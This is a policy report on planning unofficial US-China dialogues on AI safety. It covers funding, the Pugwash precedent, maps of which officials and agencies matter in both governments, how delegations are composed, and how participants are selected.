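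These requirements can be too strict. *Third-Party Requirements in Track Two* (Gbodossou, 2014) examines African conflicts, including those in South Africa, Biafra and Liberia, and argues that the usual criteria for a third party's identity, expertise and status can prevent useful interventions, and that unorthodox facilitators have sometimes succeeded. A few selected cases can show that such facilitators may succeed, but not how often. In AI dialogues, technical competence looks like the hardest requirement to drop, though a convener can hire technical experts.

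### What a series costs

Founders Pledge says a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. That includes hotel and conference rooms for a week, and briefings before and after. A three-year series with two sessions a year would therefore cost between $600,000 and $1.8 million.

Founders Pledge made or advised on these grants for US-China dialogues:

| Dialogue | Grant |
| --- | --- |
| Brookings, on AI | $100,000 |
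| INHR-CACDA, for a session on AI and biology | €115,000 |
| Carnegie China | $100,000 |
| Pacific Forum and its Chinese partner CFISS, on nuclear risks | $200,000 |

A $100,000 grant would pay for one session at the bottom of the cost range, or a third of a session at the top. A convener promising participants a second and third year therefore needs several such grants or one donor who gives much more. These figures date from about 2024, and Founders Pledge's list of usual costs doesn't mention salaries for the people who work between sessions, so a budget based on it may fall short.

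Founders Pledge considers the price reasonable because research projects, roundtables and newspaper articles are less direct ways to reach the same policymakers. This argument depends on the dialogue actually reaching them, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

### Cyrus Eaton and the Pugwash scientists

Cyrus Eaton was an American industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways. In July 1955 he offered to pay for the conference of scientists that the philosopher Bertrand Russell was planning, provided it met at Eaton's lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The organisers refused, and also turned down the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. After the Suez crisis ruined a plan to meet in New Delhi, they accepted Eaton's offer but insisted that he keep the conference separate from his other activities (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*).

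Cyrus Eaton alone paid for the first two Pugwash conferences, in 1957 and 1958. The third, in Austria in September 1958, relied mainly on public money. About a dozen private donors gave another $24,000 (roughly a quarter of a million dollars in today's prices), including $10,000 from Eaton. He then insisted on giving one of the closing speeches in Vienna. He also praised the Soviet Union on American television and corresponded with Khrushchev. After the organisers decided to publish nothing from the second conference, he issued a public statement discussing it.

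American newspapers often mistook Eaton's opinions for the scientists', and the American organisers worried about looking like "Eaton's puppets". The Ford Foundation declined to fund the conferences, partly because they seemed too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying. In autumn 1960 three American organisers announced that Eaton could no longer support any conference and could attend only as a guest.

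Having Eaton as a donor damaged Pugwash in Washington but not in Moscow, where he was highly regarded. The Soviet organisers thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem. A US-China convener could also have a donor who reassures one government but alarms the other.

The damage came from Eaton's other public statements, so a written promise not to interfere would not have solved the problem. The Americans themselves said that he had no say in what the conferences discussed. Guest and colleagues cite Eaton as a warning and recommend foundations that people don't associate with one party or with a hawkish or dovish position on the other country.

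Doing without Eaton also caused problems. At the second conference, his assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff helped to process nearly 1,000 pages and worked through the night so that participants had a record of each day's discussion by morning. In the summer of 1959 the organisers met in Baden, near Vienna, without his money or office staff. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who did much of the organising, thought the meeting was less effective, probably because it lacked proper organisation. There were other difficulties too, as official test-ban talks were deadlocked at the time and some sessions in Baden became heated. But for the next conference, that August, the organisers returned to Pugwash and to Royon's staff.

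### Whose money to take

Founders Pledge would ideally have funders from neutral countries with no stake in the outcome, or several funders together. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had more than one funder, but not neutral ones. It took money from the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia. It still continued through two American administrations, so a dialogue can survive without neutral money, though such money may help.

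Suspicion of donors is sometimes reasonable. Founders Pledge notes that the KGB and the Stasi, the Soviet and East German security services, put money and agents into Western peace movements. Evangelista (2025) recounts in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* that the US government secretly funded university work on peace and security into the 1960s. Private foundations supported the field generously in the 1970s and 1980s but lost interest after the Cold War. A convener can address suspicion by naming its donors in the invitation. It has little protection against foundations losing interest, other than not depending on just one.

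Giving Western money to a Chinese institution is harder. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, bars Chinese bodies from accepting funding for activities in China from foreign groups that have neither registered an office nor filed the activity with the authorities. Donors may face legal limits of their own. The grant may also look like an influence operation in Beijing, especially if the donor has funded security work, while in Washington it may look like a subsidy to the Chinese state or to sensitive technology. Paying an American or third-country convener, which then handles bookings such as the hotel, is often simpler for a Western donor.

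American conveners are also subject to the Logan Act of 1799, which makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Founders Pledge advises them to say clearly that they are unofficial and to keep their own government informed. Rules on foreign money and contacts can change between sessions, so a lawyer in each country should check the plan before each one.

### Are good hotels a waste of money?

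Founders Pledge defends spending on business-class flights, good hotels, catered meals and, where culturally appropriate, free drinks. Influential people may expect these or take them as a sign of respect. Nearly all the organisers and participants it interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, and several said that drinks in the evening helped people speak frankly. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and talk more openly outside them. Founders Pledge argues that cheaper dialogues are not necessarily better value if expensive ones achieve more.

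The argument for paying for comfort depends mostly on whether comfort helps the dialogue. People who say it does are often the ones who enjoy it, and nobody seems to have compared expensive dialogues with cheap ones. Donors could spend the same money on curing diseases, as Founders Pledge acknowledges. Luxury can also put people off. In May 2025 China banned alcohol at working meals for party and government bodies, and scholars from state universities may not want to risk finding out whether the rule covers them.

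The early Pugwash meetings suggest spending on time together rather than luxury. Eaton's guests had several days of shared meals and boat trips, but some slept in nearby houses and they sometimes ate in a converted lobster-packing shed. An extra night with everyone staying in the same modest hotel and eating together is probably a better use of money than a grander hotel that people leave after the last session. Business-class seats are easier to justify for an elderly scientist who would otherwise stay home than for the whole delegation.

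## How do organisers work out who matters?

Once a dialogue has a convener and funding, the organisers can use a stakeholder map to work out whom it needs to reach. The map lists the people and institutions that shape a decision, with notes on what each knows, what each can influence and who can reach them. Most of the people on it hold office and can't attend a Track 2 meeting, so the organisers invite people who have the knowledge those officials need or whom the officials will listen to.

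### Drawing the map

1. Name the decision that the dialogue hopes to inform.
2. List who makes that decision in each country, who advises them and who could block it.
3. For each person or institution, record what they know, how much influence they have and who could reach them.
4. Look for gaps, such as an official nobody can reach or a subject nobody understands.
5. Check which existing dialogues already reach the same people.

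"AI safety" is too broad a topic for mapping who matters, because nearly every agency in both capitals has some claim to it. The question "Which AI incidents should each government report to the other?" is narrow enough, and the governments don't seem to have answered it. They agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the channel wasn't yet working and that senior officials were contacting each other directly. Public statements don't identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

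Organisers should also ask whether the decision suits an unofficial meeting. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, looked for common ground in policy documents and then assigned topics to different tracks. They assigned governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors, and suggested that Track 2 take up newer approaches to safety and governance. Unofficial experts can still prepare proposals on the governments' topics, but they can't settle them.

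Blockers are easy to miss because they may have no interest in safety. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule had nothing to do with incident reporting, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected Chinese officials to bring up export controls in the AI talks (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026).

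Influence is harder to record than knowledge, since people well known abroad may have little influence at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the fullest published map of both governments, warns that some of the most important Chinese players on AI may rarely deal with foreigners. Organisers can look for gaps by checking whether anyone can name a person who could get half an hour with a given official next month.

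### Washington in late 2026

President Trump makes the final decision, and his advisers disagree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations he was already running. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and the Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone who wants a part in the talks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent pushed for months for the November chip rule, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer supported him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes the chip rules, wanted a less restrictive policy. Anyone working out who mattered in Washington in October needed contacts in both camps, because nobody could be sure which would win.

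The newest person who matters at the White House is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), one of Clayton's main priorities is how companies report incidents, and the force is considering making reports mandatory. Trump said it would consult AI companies and public interest groups, among others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force is therefore the obvious place to send a dialogue's proposal on incidents, before the February deadline.

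Asia Society drew its map before Clayton's appointment, when the Office of the National Cyber Director, another White House body, was trying to take the lead on advanced models. Such a map becomes outdated quickly, so every entry needs a date.

The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be the natural choice for talks about escalation. Jacob Helberg runs the department's work on Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that protects AI supply chains. Asia Society thinks he has shown little interest in governing advanced models, so whether organisers should include him depends on whether the dialogue will cover chips.

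The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department and has the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models. It can make recommendations but can't stop a company from releasing a model. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, meaning that the people who can evaluate the models are often not the ones with power.

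The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, has much more bureaucratic power than CAISI and wants a large role in assessing models. As an intelligence agency, it would be an awkward participant in early talks with China. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a Top Secret setting. Former staff of either agency would know much that they couldn't discuss with Chinese guests.

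Military AI needs its own entries on the organisers' list of who matters. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but the Pentagon would have to carry it out, and the two countries' military talks run separately from the AI channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September.

Congress can pass its own laws or withhold money. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that some members want tough legal limits on chip sales to China. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development altogether, though one member's view is weak evidence of what a majority would support. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, so organisers should redo this part of the map when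 the new Congress sits in January.

Small teams at the AI companies know the models best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, but only voluntarily. Until companies are required to report incidents, one of them could block an agreement between the two governments just by keeping an incident to itself.

### Beijing in late 2026

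China spreads authority over AI at least as widely. The table draws mainly on Asia Society, and its details about standards come from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers early 2025.

| Body | Main role in AI | Worth knowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international talks | Lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other agencies |
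| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | A vice-minister sometimes represents China at AI safety meetings abroad |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Set up an AI standards committee with a safety group in December 2024 |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, data centres, investment | Gaining influence, but pays little attention to model safety |
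| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms, data security | Clears generative AI services for public use |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade tools | The planning commission can step in on sensitive cases |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence; cybercrime and network security | Strong cyber expertise, but less visible abroad |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses and risks | Has its own channel for passing assessments of AI upwards |

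Senior party figures sit above these bodies. Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office, holds a post on the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration, so the agency's warnings may reach the top leadership quickly. Ding Xuexiang heads the Central Science and Technology Commission. In January 2025 he called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade with the United States, and leads the Chinese side of the AI talks.

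In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Cai might lead those talks. By September, according to China Daily, He, not Cai, was leading the delegation in New York. Outsiders mapping who matters in Beijing have to guess a lot, so the Chinese partner should correct the American draft. The Americans can do the same for the map of Washington, where a foreigner might reasonably but mistakenly assume that the State Department leads on diplomacy.

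State-linked institutes often have people who can speak in unofficial meetings when ministry staff can't. The Foreign Ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which is separate from the Tsinghua centre that partners with Brookings. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations has close ties to the security authorities, so it may offer a route to officials whom other institutes can't reach. Anything said to its staff may also reach the security services. A December 2024 essay from one of its research centres called for preventing the misuse of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

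Chinese companies that work on AI safety are easier to identify than they used to be. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to fund safety teams and test their models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, then asked each company how its safety team was organised. An organiser looking for the people on these teams could start by asking CAICT.

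### Similar names, different jobs

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is only a partial counterpart to CAISI, although the Chinese institutions that launched it in Paris in February 2025 presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. CAISI is a government agency whose staff test models, while CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. Several of its members test models, but the network itself doesn't. Concordia AI noted soon after the launch that CnAISDA claimed government backing but that no government representative had publicly endorsed it.

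If an organiser invited one person from CAISI and one from CnAISDA, the American might be able to describe last month's tests, while the Chinese guest might have to refer questions about testing to another institute. An evaluator from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member that has published its own framework for managing advanced AI risks, would be a closer match. However, Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with companies as CAISI's do.

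The two commerce ministries are also poor counterparts. Both control exports, but the American one also tests AI models through CAISI, while in China other bodies test and clear them. The Cyberspace Administration of China has a similar name to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but the American agency helps to defend networks, whereas the Chinese one censors online content and decides whether the public can use a generative AI service. The US has no general system for clearing models, although in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. A session on how governments approve new models would therefore need an adviser to a Chinese regulator and, on the American side, probably someone from a company.

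### Geneva, May 2024

The best-documented case of mismatched delegations is the official AI meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Pakistan Today, citing the Chinese Foreign Ministry, reports that Yang's delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the party's foreign affairs office. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments.

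Yang was responsible for relations with the United States, not AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from this that Beijing saw the talks, like earlier climate talks, partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to chip restrictions and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

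Ryan Hass told the Brookings podcast that the meeting was "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation for the mismatched expectations, though he was outside government at the time. Geopolitechs describes it more favourably, as a first meeting meant to get talks started. Both governments called the talks constructive, but governments say that about many meetings. The complaints each side brought fit Hass's account better.

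Observers disagree about who was missing, but both sides sent people who knew something about AI. Four of the Chinese agencies fund, plan or regulate technology at home, and the American delegation included the director of the AI Safety Institute. This does not fit well with MacCarthy and Schonander's account, which says that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, letting the discussion drift into politics and trade. It also does not fit well with Asia Society's claim that both sides relied on generalists. The attendance suggests that poor preparation did more damage than the choice of attendees.

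MacCarthy and Schonander recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts in future, while Hass wants both governments to agree on the agenda and expected results before anyone travels. Track 2 organisers can do both with little effort if each convener writes down the decision it thinks the meeting is about and the roles it plans to send, then exchanges drafts with the other. If one writes "stabilise relations" and the other writes "compare model tests", they can still change the invitations.

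Asia Society seems to go too far when it also blames the generalist staffing for the channel's disappearance after the 2024 election. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks when it took office, and the troubles at CAISI suggest that technical staff might not have protected the channel either.

### Which dialogues already reach them?

Dialogues can overlap in subject, in participants or in both. Overlap in subject can be useful, because officials have more reason to trust an answer that two groups reached separately. Overlap in participants is more worrying, because if the same professor attends four dialogues, a minister may hear one person's opinion four times.

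A new series that reached only CnAISDA's best-known figures would add little, because the International Dialogues on AI Safety already involve some of them. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed statements from those dialogues and, according to Asia Society, helped to bring CnAISDA's institutions together. The clearest gap is on the American side, where CAISI's staff and other US officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. A Track 2 dialogue can't include serving CAISI staff, but it can invite former staff who still know the team.

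Public information won't show all the overlap, since many conveners keep their guest lists private. Organisers can ask other conveners which institutions they reach, without asking for names. A donor that funds several series may know more than any single convener. If an existing dialogue reaches most of the map, adding a session to it will probably be quicker than building trust in a new group.

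### A worked example: AI and biological weapons

Suppose a convener has twelve seats for each side in a dialogue on AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The convener names the decision to be discussed, which is whether one government should warn the other when tests show that a model gives serious help of that kind, and what test result should trigger the warning.

The subject seems promising for unofficial talks. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that he has heard Chinese participants worry about terrorists using AI in this way. But he doubts that Trump and Xi could easily discuss something so sensitive.

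In Washington, Bessent would negotiate the arrangement, and Clayton's recommendations would affect what companies must report. In Beijing, He Lifeng would negotiate, and the leaders above him would have to approve it. CAISI and the companies could advise on the American side, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could advise on the Chinese side. The second version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers biological misuse and grades risks, so the people who wrote it could also advise. Security services in either country could block the plan, because a warning about a model might reveal how it was tested. A company could block it by refusing to share results.

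The map includes plenty of people who know about AI but nobody who works with pathogens. The Energy Department's experts may not fill this gap, because the department's tests covered nuclear and radiological risks. The convener needs biologists, outbreak investigators and people who screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening might let a company catch someone trying to build a dangerous virus.

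The Nuclear Threat Initiative's AI-Bio Forum and the INHR-CACDA dialogue already cover this subject. The convener should ask the organisers of both whether warnings between governments have come up. If they have, the convener could offer to pay for a session in one of the two series. If they haven't, it can go ahead with the seats below.

Each side fills the same functions, though often with people from different kinds of institution. Model testers and company staff get two seats each, because one tester can question another's methods and companies differ in how they decide on a release. One person may cover two functions, which frees a seat. Organisers then choose the individuals and decide how senior they should be.

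| Function to fill on each side | Seats |
| --- | --- |
| Tests AI models for biological misuse | 2 |
| Decides on safeguards or releases at an AI company | 2 |
| Does laboratory research on dangerous pathogens | 1 |
| Investigates disease outbreaks, natural or deliberate | 1 |
| Screens orders for synthetic DNA | 1 |
| Has worked on biological arms control | 1 |
| Drafts AI standards or reporting rules | 1 |
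| Has run an emergency warning system between governments | 1 |
| Can brief the finance and trade officials who lead the AI talks | 1 |
| Can brief the security services or the military | 1 |

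## Who is usually invited, who is missing, and how can the group be widened?

Organisers who have listed the functions they need, as in the twelve seats for a dialogue on biological weapons, still have to choose people to fill them. Most begin with people they know, who tend to come from the small group on each side invited to most US-China dialogues. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University is one example. Xiao takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua series and joined the Chinese delegation to the National Committee's digital economy dialogue in October 2025. Xiao also hosted CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast in which other experienced Track 2 participants discussed whether these meetings are merely talk. Inviting Xiao makes sense, but it becomes a problem when every organiser fills every seat with people they already know.

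### Why the same people come back

Many conveners keep their guest lists private, but the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the eight Americans and sixteen Chinese who met in Beijing that October. Seven of the eight Americans had attended the committee's October 2024 round, and five of those seven had also been at its December 2023 round. Eleven of the sixteen Chinese delegates had attended at least one of those earlier rounds.

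The Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues that the US Defense Department funded between 2004 and 2019 provide the best argument for inviting the same people back. Chinese delegates arrived at the first meetings with prepared talking points. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that it took three to five years before the two sides trusted each other enough to talk frankly outside the formal sessions. Chinese participants then began to mention which subjects were under debate in Beijing, and sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans.

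Santoro helped organise the series, so he had reason to think well of it. But Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the People's Liberation Army, makes a similar judgement in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020). She thinks meeting almost the same people twice a year helped build trust.

Progress can also be uneven. Ryan Hass said on the Brookings podcast that over seven years of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others suddenly achieved a lot. Someone who attends only once may see only a bad meeting. Brookings (2025) describes the two sides of that series as "consistent teams".

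Inviting regulars is also convenient, because the host already knows that they can follow a technical argument in English, can reach someone in a ministry, and won't give interviews about the meeting. A newcomer might fail on all three counts, and the host would get the blame.

Each side also tends to name its own delegation, so a convener can directly widen only half of the group. In the nuclear series, Santoro and Gromoll found that the quality of discussion varied with the expertise and rank of China's delegates. Santoro (2022) says in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that both expertise and rank fell sharply from 2018. The Americans couldn't choose better Chinese delegates, and much of the funding ended.

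Even the size of the delegations can be hard to control. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes its digital economy participants as evenly divided. The first meeting, in 2019, had ten people from each country, and the 2024 meeting in Washington had ten Chinese and eleven Americans. But the 2023 meeting in Suzhou had thirteen Chinese and seven Americans, and the 2025 meeting in Beijing had twice as many Chinese as Americans. The Chinese side may bring more people to meetings in China because they don't have to fly there from abroad.

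### What familiarity costs

People who have heard each other's positions many times can stop examining them. Santoro and Gromoll recall that in the nuclear dialogues, each side eventually stated its position on Taiwan and moved on. Santoro adds that participants spent years explaining their countries' positions and very little time working out how to bring them closer, except occasionally in tabletop exercises, where they acted out a crisis.

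The digital economy agreements also repeat recommendations. All three from 2023 to 2025 recommend cooperation on AI in healthcare and on climate or green technology. The 2024 agreement asks both governments to define their "national security" restrictions more clearly, and notes that earlier agreements asked for the same thing. This repetition is only weak evidence of stale thinking, because a good recommendation that governments ignore is worth repeating. The 2025 agreement also has new ideas, including a dialogue on loss of control.

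A group can also lose its dissenters without anyone deciding to exclude them. People who think the meetings are useless stop coming, so after a few years nearly everyone left thinks the dialogue is useful.

The third drawback is a lack of technical knowledge. Xu and Sun, in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, wrote after the Geneva talks of May 2024 that most participants in Track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals. They give no count, but Sun works at Tsinghua CISS and is well placed to know. They argue that scientists and company experts would move the discussion from politics to solving technical problems. That seems right for a subject such as model testing but less likely for chips, since a scientist whose laboratory can't buy them may have stronger political feelings than a retired diplomat.

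### The 24 delegates of October 2025

The table sorts the delegates in the National Committee's October 2025 agreement by the main post listed for each.

| Sector | Chinese delegates | American delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities and research institutes | 10 | 2 |
| Companies, investors and consultancies | 3 | 4 |
| Industry associations | 3 | 1 |
| Non-profit organisations | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

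Half of the 24 delegates came from universities or research institutes, and ten of those twelve were Chinese. Half of the Americans came from business: two investors, an insurance executive and a consultant. Only four delegates had AI in their job titles. Three of them were Chinese and had attended neither of the two previous rounds, so the Chinese side had apparently begun to change its delegation as AI became more important.

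None of the 24 delegates was listed as working for a developer of the most advanced AI models or for an organisation that tests them. The delegates seem to have recognised this gap. They recommended that the two countries work on compatible methods for testing models, wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold their own dialogue on loss of control, and asked for AI companies to be part of future dialogues.

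This dialogue was about the digital economy, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed AI safety meeting. It makes sense to include a semiconductor executive in a discussion of semiconductors. We can't infer from the participant list who attends INHR-CACDA or the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Counting participants by their current posts would also miss some government experience. The American leader, Dennis Blair, is listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, but he is also an admiral and a former director of national intelligence. The Chinese leader, Xu Lin, is listed as the head of a green finance association and an investment fund, but used to work at the National Development and Reform Commission.

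Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. Zhang Weizhi, for example, has posts at two universities and sits on an industry association's expert committee. The list doesn't include anyone's age, sex, political party or views on the other country, or show who made useful contributions. It also omits people who declined. AI companies that refuse invitations pose a different problem from companies that were never invited, and a convener can tell which problem it has by keeping a private record of invitations and refusals.

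### Kimmel's poll

In September 2026, Kimmel published a small poll suggesting that a dialogue's conclusions depend partly on who attends. He asked two groups about twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety, some taken from Siddiqui and colleagues' paper on promising topics. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety.

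Both groups scored every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks could lead to meaningful progress) and value (its importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI). They broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics as more than 50% feasible, presumably an average score above 3. These were nuclear risk, on which the two presidents had already reached an agreement in 2024, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

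When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

A convener might have sent both governments a long list of proposals if they had invited only the Track 2 group, but just two proposals if they had invited only the former officials.

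Thirteen people are too few to prove this. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3, which could push a topic over the midpoint. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic, but the same six people scored them all, so a couple of optimists could have raised every average.

Kimmel found the officials through contacts from his years as a diplomat, and the Track 2 group through contacts and referrals. People often refer others who think as they do. Different contacts might have produced a smaller gap, or none.

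Even if the gap in optimism is reliable, the poll doesn't show what caused it. Track 2 work may make people more optimistic, or optimistic people may choose to do it. The officials' judgment may be better because they have watched talks fail, or those failures may have made them too pessimistic about a new subject. A better study would survey everyone who attended several series, including the Chinese participants, before and after they discussed the topics with former negotiators. It could then check which group's forecasts came true. Until someone does that, the poll supports inviting both groups without assuming that either is right.

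### What to look for in a participant

Guest and colleagues list qualities that help people engage constructively, adapted from two handbooks on Track 2, one by Jones and one by Burgess and Burgess. They recommend people who:

- understand how hard the problem is, both technically and politically
- tend to follow the dialogue's rules
- have good connections to the groups it hopes to influence
- are ready to look beyond official positions and develop new ideas
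- want to solve the problem
- have good interpersonal skills
- have a reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy

The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups within a country, so the list omits some things that an AI dialogue needs. It leaves out technical knowledge, although Guest and colleagues assume elsewhere that most participants will have a technical background. It also leaves out age and sex.

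A convener that applied the list carelessly would choose the usual participants again, because it can easily tell whether people it knows are trustworthy and follow the rules. To find out the same about a new candidate, it could ask two people from different institutions, or invite the candidate to an online session first.

The qualities can also conflict. Someone with excellent connections to a ministry may be reluctant to question its position. It makes more sense to require only honesty and willingness to follow the rules from everyone, and to look for the other qualities across the delegation as a whole. For example, a delegation can include a brilliant model tester with no political contacts alongside a well-connected former diplomat.

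### Company safety staff and model evaluators

Safety staff at AI companies know which safeguards their companies actually use and which have failed. David Edelman told Brookings that "intergovernmental" usually means companies aren't invited, even though AI is largely a private-sector invention. Track 2 is therefore one of the few places where these staff could explain their work to experts from the other country.

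Employers have good reasons not to send them. *Topics for Track IIs*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives two. A dialogue might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal what a company's systems can do. There may also be less public evidence of interest on the Chinese side. IAPS knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from leaders of Chinese AI companies than from American ones, though some people from Chinese companies had signed the International Dialogues' Beijing statement. A company's safety team may have concerns even if the company hasn't voiced any publicly.

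To include a company employee, organisers can send the employer the questions in advance and invite the employee to one session. They should also check what the employee works on. Fu Hongyu, a guest on the Tsinghua podcast, runs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute. He can speak about industry, but someone who runs safety tests on Alibaba's models would know different things.

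Former employees are easier to recruit. In April 2026, Karson Elmgren, who used to work at OpenAI, went to Shanghai and Beijing with a former White House cybersecurity official and a former Pentagon AI official. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), the three describe presenting on loss of control at two open forums and then talking privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. They say some of the most substantive conversations happened outside the formal sessions. This is their own account of a six-day trip, but it suggests that short visits can be a way to meet people whom no Chinese partner has nominated.

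Model evaluators can say whether a proposed warning threshold is measurable. Without an evaluator, a group may agree that governments should report "dangerous" test results without noticing that their laboratories define danger differently. Serving government evaluators can't attend, and good counterparts can be hard to find. For example, CnAISDA is only a partial Chinese equivalent of CAISI.

Letting a technical institution host may help widen the group. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, a Chinese technical body. They met at a site the technology centre runs, and participants came from technical institutes as well as research centres. Organisers of an AI dialogue could similarly ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory to host a day on testing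 methods.

Reluctant specialists may need time before they take part fully. Officers from the Second Artillery, which operated China's nuclear missiles, stayed away from the early nuclear dialogues. In the late 2000s they began to attend, but they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they took seats at the table and presented papers. A Carnegie Endowment (2011) study had recommended cultivating experts in the force and warned that pressure could make matters worse. Company engineers who are nervous about joining an AI dialogue could also start by mostly listening.

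Track 2 dialogues can't include everyone who knows something important. After informal nuclear talks with a Chinese delegation of scholars, analysts and former officers, a US State Department spokesperson said that such talks can't replace formal negotiations, which need people who can speak authoritatively on matters that China's government compartmentalizes (Dawn, *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*). If only a few serving officials know how China would handle an AI warning, changing the guest list won't provide the answer.

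### Sceptics and both American parties

Sceptics ask questions that enthusiasts may forget, such as how to tell whether the other side is cheating. A proposal that holds up under their questions is also easier to defend in Washington. Hass says he has heard doubts about Track 2 inside and outside government, so sceptics are not hard to find.

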